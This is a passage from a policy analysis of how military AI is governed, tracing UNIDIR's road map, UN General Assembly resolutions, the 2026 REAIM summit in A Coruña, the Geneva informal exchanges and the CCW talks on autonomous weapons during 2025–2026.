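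The best reply is that a UN process need not work by consensus. The road map does not require it, and the General Assembly could vote, as it did on resolution 79/239. But principles that a major military power had voted against would probably have little influence on its armed forces. Even if the global text were weak, the Declaration's endorsers could still keep their stricter promises to each other. Persi Paoli and his co-authors are encouraged by the consensus on UNESCO's recommendation and the other texts they cite. That consensus is fair evidence that states can agree on general principles, but much weaker evidence that they would agree to report accidents, which would require them to reveal something about their own weapons and mistakes.

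Duplication is a more immediate problem. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that AI appeared on the agendas of forums inside and outside the UN in 2025, while talks on autonomous weapons spread from Geneva to New York. Another process would add to the work of already stretched small delegations. The UN General Assembly had recognised the risk of overlap in resolution 79/239, which mentions the need for "complementarity" between the talks on autonomous weapons and those on military AI more broadly.

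UNIDIR answers that a general framework would make specialist talks more focused by reducing the pressure to expand their scope. The target-ranking example supports this, because without a broader forum, states that want to discuss such a system must either stretch the CCW mandate or go outside the UN. But the benefit depends on a clear division of labour, and the road map does not provide one for borderline cases, such as a ranking system that an army could connect to a weapon with a software update.

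The last objection is that the road map would give companies a formal place in the talks, which could let the industry gain so much influence over the rule-makers that the rules serve its interests (regulatory capture). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2025) listed "the dangers of war profiteering" among the concerns in its own submission to the Secretary-General, though it was not responding to UNIDIR. Persi Paoli's programme also has closer ties to the industry than a neutral adviser ideally might, since Microsoft helps to fund it and is its partner in RAISE.

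There is still a strong case for including companies. They build many of the systems, know how to test them and would have to carry out much of what states agreed. They would have no vote, and academics and campaigners would be there to challenge them. Persi Paoli and Afina also point out that governments, as the industry's customers, can use contracts to insist on safety and transparency.

These safeguards work only if the other participants can afford to attend, which is easier for a large software company than for a campaign group from a poor country. The road map's recommendation on outside experts contains no rules on conflicts of interest. A modest start would be to require all participants, including research institutes as well as companies, to declare their military contracts and sources of funding.

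## 2026: the argument tested in A Coruña, Geneva and New York

Between December 2025 and November 2026, support for the UN track on military AI grew, while fewer states endorsed REAIM's new text than its earlier ones. The United States had backed both tracks in 2024 but did not back the UN resolution of December 2025 or the REAIM text of February 2026.

### The Secretary-General's report and resolution 80/58

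The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 (A/80/78) summarises the views states submitted under resolution 79/239. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, call it the first report by a Secretary-General on AI in the military domain. It presents states' views "without prejudice to their individual positions", so it is not a record of agreement among them.

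Resolution 80/58 gave states three days in Geneva in 2026 to discuss the report's observations and conclusions, the norms that various governments had proposed, and what to do next. States would not negotiate anything at the meeting, and UNODA was to write a factual summary for the First Committee that autumn. The resolution also opened the meeting to the "full participation" of companies, academics and civil society, whereas a year earlier outside experts could only send in written views.

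The General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. That was eight more votes in favour than in 2024, but three more against. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. The United States said the text risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global governance regime, Klare reported.

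The resolution's sponsors had tried to prevent that sort of worry. The Netherlands told the First Committee on 6 November that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out national policies. It and South Korea therefore proposed going step by step and did not presume a "fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an unofficial, machine-made record. Persi Paoli had given much the same advice in Seoul, when he warned against going "too fast, too soon", but this cautious approach did not keep US support.

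Russia's objections were different and bear more directly on his argument. Its delegate said the draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use and favoured non-inclusive formats, above all REAIM. He also opposed the role it gave companies and campaigners, and saw little point in paying for a new meeting when the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. Iran, which planned to abstain, likewise called "responsible application" ambiguous and selective.

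Russia distrusted the UN talks partly because REAIM had helped prepare for them. The complaint about the Disarmament Commission also has some merit, since the Commission already had an agenda item on new technologies and international security. But that item was not a dedicated process on military AI. Belarus, which made a similar case for using existing bodies, also wanted to send parts of the subject to the CCW expert group, which would have kept the division between forums that UNIDIR wanted to overcome.

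### The A Coruña summit

Spain hosted the third REAIM summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026. The organisers had planned it for the second half of 2025, and RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) suggests that REAIM lost some momentum during the delay. UNIDIR held regional consultations for the summit in 2025 and ran sessions at the event. UNIDIR (2026) reported that it led discussions there on putting principles for responsible AI into practice.

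The summit's text, Pathways to Action, describes REAIM as a platform to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement and reinforce parallel initiatives. In 2025, UNIDIR had similarly called REAIM and the Political Declaration "incubators for policy action". Supporters of the text accepted a supporting role for the summits. The text notes the two General Assembly resolutions, the Secretary-General's report and the CCW expert group, but not the Political Declaration, which the Seoul Blueprint had listed.

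Much of REAIM's text concerns what governments can do at home. It invites them to test each system for defined uses, keep audit trails, and consider naming an official, such as a chief responsible AI officer, to coordinate the work. It also invites them to bear in mind that AI, including artificial general intelligence and even superintelligence, may advance faster than the methods for checking it.

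If REAIM is an incubator, its text should contain proposals the UN could use. The measures between states are the best place to look, because UNIDIR had already suggested several in its road map.

| UNIDIR's road map, 2025 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exchange information | Share national policies and methods for legal reviews and risk assessments, where security allows |
| Notify other states of certain exercises or deployments that involve AI | No notification; joint seminars and table-top exercises instead |
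| Report accidents or near misses | Incident reporting, but only among the national measures |
| Set up joint groups of technical experts | Visits or exchanges at facilities and centres of excellence |
| Help states with less expertise | Regional centres, directories of contacts and cooperation on technology |

Pathways to Action adds one useful idea, that states should consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis, but it is otherwise mostly the milder of the two documents. A government could follow every suggestion it makes about other states without telling a rival that an AI system had failed or was about to be used in a military exercise.

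The text also omits human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which the Blueprint had stressed. RSIS finds this unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals. It notes that all of them voted against or abstained on resolution 80/23, a separate 2025 General Assembly text about AI and nuclear weapons. But the United States had supported the Blueprint, including its nuclear passage, so the interests of nuclear powers cannot be the whole explanation. The text also leaves out two other proposals by GC REAIM, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts. RSIS thinks states were wary of the cost.

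### Did the UN draw states away from REAIM?

Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 35 of the 80 states present had signed when the summit closed on 5 February. By 26 February, RSIS had counted 40 endorsements and put attendance at 85. Even on the later count, fewer than half of the attending states had endorsed the text, compared with about two thirds in Seoul. It was also the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China supported.

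Some observers, whom RSIS does not name, blamed the new UN track for the split. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea, which lead REAIM, sponsored the UN resolutions to bring REAIM's ideas to a wider audience. That explains the two governments' intentions well, but other governments could still have welcomed the resolutions and then decided that they no longer needed to sign anything in Spain.

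The numbers are consistent with this. About 45 states attended the summit without endorsing its text, and only 26 UN members had not voted for resolution 80/58. So at least roughly 20 of the 45 had voted for the UN text two months earlier. They may have preferred the UN, but they may also have found it easier to vote for a resolution that asked for a meeting than to endorse a text about how their own armed forces should test and document AI.

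The two most important absences, those of China and the United States, are easier to judge. China had already declined to endorse the Blueprint in September 2024, before anyone had introduced a UN resolution on military AI. The United States stayed out of Pathways to Action but also opposed the UN resolution, so it had not swapped REAIM for the UN track. RSIS points instead to worsening relations between the United States and China, and between the United States and Europe, where a dispute over Greenland had intensified in the weeks before the summit. This seems the more likely explanation for the US absence, though it does little to explain why smaller states dropped out.

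### The United States and the Political Declaration

Voting against a UN process does not withdraw a state from the Political Declaration. A government that dislikes global regimes might even prefer voluntary measures that it wrote itself. The United States objected to resolution 80/58 because of where the UN talks could lead, and that objection would apply much less to the declaration's measures.

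Still, the change in American policy weakens one part of the case for complementarity. The endorsers promised to promote the measures in other forums, and the United States would have been the obvious country to bring its experience of testing and oversight to the General Assembly, but in 2025 it voted against the meeting where it could have done so.

The Declaration is also more vulnerable to a change of government than REAIM is. REAIM has had three host countries, and RSIS argues that middle powers could keep the summits going without either superpower, although nobody had announced a fourth host when it wrote. The Declaration began in one foreign ministry, so without American leadership the other endorsing states would have to find someone else to convene them, though they can go on applying the ten measures at home. We cannot tell from the votes in New York or the list of endorsers in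 A Coruña whether they have needed to find another convener.

### Three days in Geneva

The informal exchanges of 15–17 June 2026 were the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices, according to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026). UNODA's agenda, *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), listed 13 sessions. Delegates were to start with basic terms, including what "military domain" means, then follow an AI system from design to disposal, and then discuss nuclear, cyber and biological risks. The listed speakers included people from universities in China and Australia, Russia's diplomatic academy, Kenya's defence ministry, the Red Cross and Microsoft.

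This was close to the breadth that UNIDIR had asked for. People with ties to the institute were also prominent. Afina was to speak on current trends, and Kerstin Vignard, Persi Paoli's co-author in 2020, on terminology. Persi Paoli himself was the only listed speaker in the last day's session on "existing and emerging normative proposals". The guiding questions were whether the various international discussions had themes in common and how talks on norms could "avoid fragmentation and ensure inclusivity".

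Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta paraphrase Persi Paoli in one sentence of *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris. According to them, he advised that discussions on military AI should build on the governance frameworks that states had already developed for AI more broadly, rather than start from scratch. This fits the road map, which would take its core principles from texts that states had adopted by consensus. The paraphrase does not mention REAIM or the Political Declaration.

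Joris and colleagues work for ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International, which campaign on free expression and privacy, and they cite Persi Paoli to support their own argument. They think governments wrongly treat military AI as separate from civilian AI, when it often runs on the same models from the same companies. Their list of possible foundations includes UNESCO's recommendation and the Global Digital Compact, as the road map did, but also the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The last two are awkward choices because the EU law does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes and the convention leaves out national defence. States could still borrow their rules on transparency or oversight, but they would have to agree to extend them to a field that the drafters deliberately excluded.

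Joris and colleagues' main criticism of the meeting is that human rights law came up only in passing. Delegates talked mostly about humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, and so about whether a system could help or hinder a soldier in telling civilians from combatants. They said much less about where the system's data came from. If a government builds a target list from facial recognition and intercepted phone records, it may violate people's right to privacy long before any fighting starts. A wide-ranging UN process would be a sensible place to fill this gap. But Russia had already objected to applying human rights law to military AI, and Iran thought it premature to say that the law fully applied, so addressing it further could reduce support for the process.

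Most of the big technology companies in the field also took no active part, according to Joris and colleagues, although Microsoft was on the programme and the organisers had invited firms to demonstrate their products. The United States and Israel did not take an active part either. Participants talked almost entirely about the duties of states and said little about what companies owe the people their products affect. UNIDIR had asked in its road map for industry to have a formal place in the talks. The Geneva meeting offered one, but that was not enough to bring in the most important firms.

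The last working session covered next steps, including, again, how to avoid duplication. Delegates generally agreed that they should meet again but reached no consensus on where or how. *AI in the Military Domain: Multilateralism at a Crossroad* (2026), a Just Security article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), described an opportunity to bring talks between governments together in "a new, consolidated forum" open to all states. Such a forum would go further than UNIDIR's road map, which would leave specialist talks where they are and connect them. It would also be harder to achieve, as the article acknowledges, given the number of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to write norms together.

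### Autumn 2026: more support and more forums

On the last day of the Geneva meeting, before governments had chosen a forum, UNIDIR announced a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security. UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026) describes the centre as the umbrella for the institute's work in the field. In October UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that the centre would launch a forum on military AI on the 22nd, for participants "from every relevant sector", along with voluntary guidelines for companies. He was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The article, an Associated Press report, calls it the first international forum for key players to tackle the issue, but three REAIM summits had already taken place.

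The centre's own web page complains that efforts to govern AI are "fragmented and uneven", and UNIDIR offers the centre as a response. One could fairly object that it has added another place to talk. Its mixed membership is also what REAIM regards as its own "distinct added value". On the other hand, the centre is permanent, and Geiss said that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all helped to fund it. Washington and Moscow were apparently willing to pay for research and discussion at a UN institute after voting against a UN meeting on much the same subject. (Persi Paoli's deputy was running his programme by then, so the forum is not evidence of his own views.)

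*UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), published on the South Korean government's website, reports that the First Committee approved the third Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI on 30 October. The vote was 171 in favour, six more than in 2024. The draft provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. This is the closest states have come to the continuing process UNIDIR wanted, although its value will depend on how often they meet and whether they have to produce anything. The draft still includes the word "responsible", to which Russia and Iran had objected a year earlier. It is unclear from the total whether the United States or Russia had changed its position.

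That was only the committee stage. A separate General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons had the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. With the resolution on nuclear weapons, the Assembly alone has three sets of texts on military uses of AI. Moving the subject to the UN has given every state a vote on it but has not yet brought it into a single process.

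In November, at a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 128 states decided to use the next two years to begin writing an international instrument on LAWS, although nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the deal and left open whether any new measures would be legally binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

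A vote on civilian AI later that month complicated the advice to build on existing frameworks. The General Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and financial issues, approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union were among those that objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Governments can still borrow the principles they agreed in earlier years. But by the end of 2026 the General Assembly's committees were much more divided over who should discuss civilian AI than over a dialogue on its military uses, so negotiators who look to civilian AI for common ground may find less than before.
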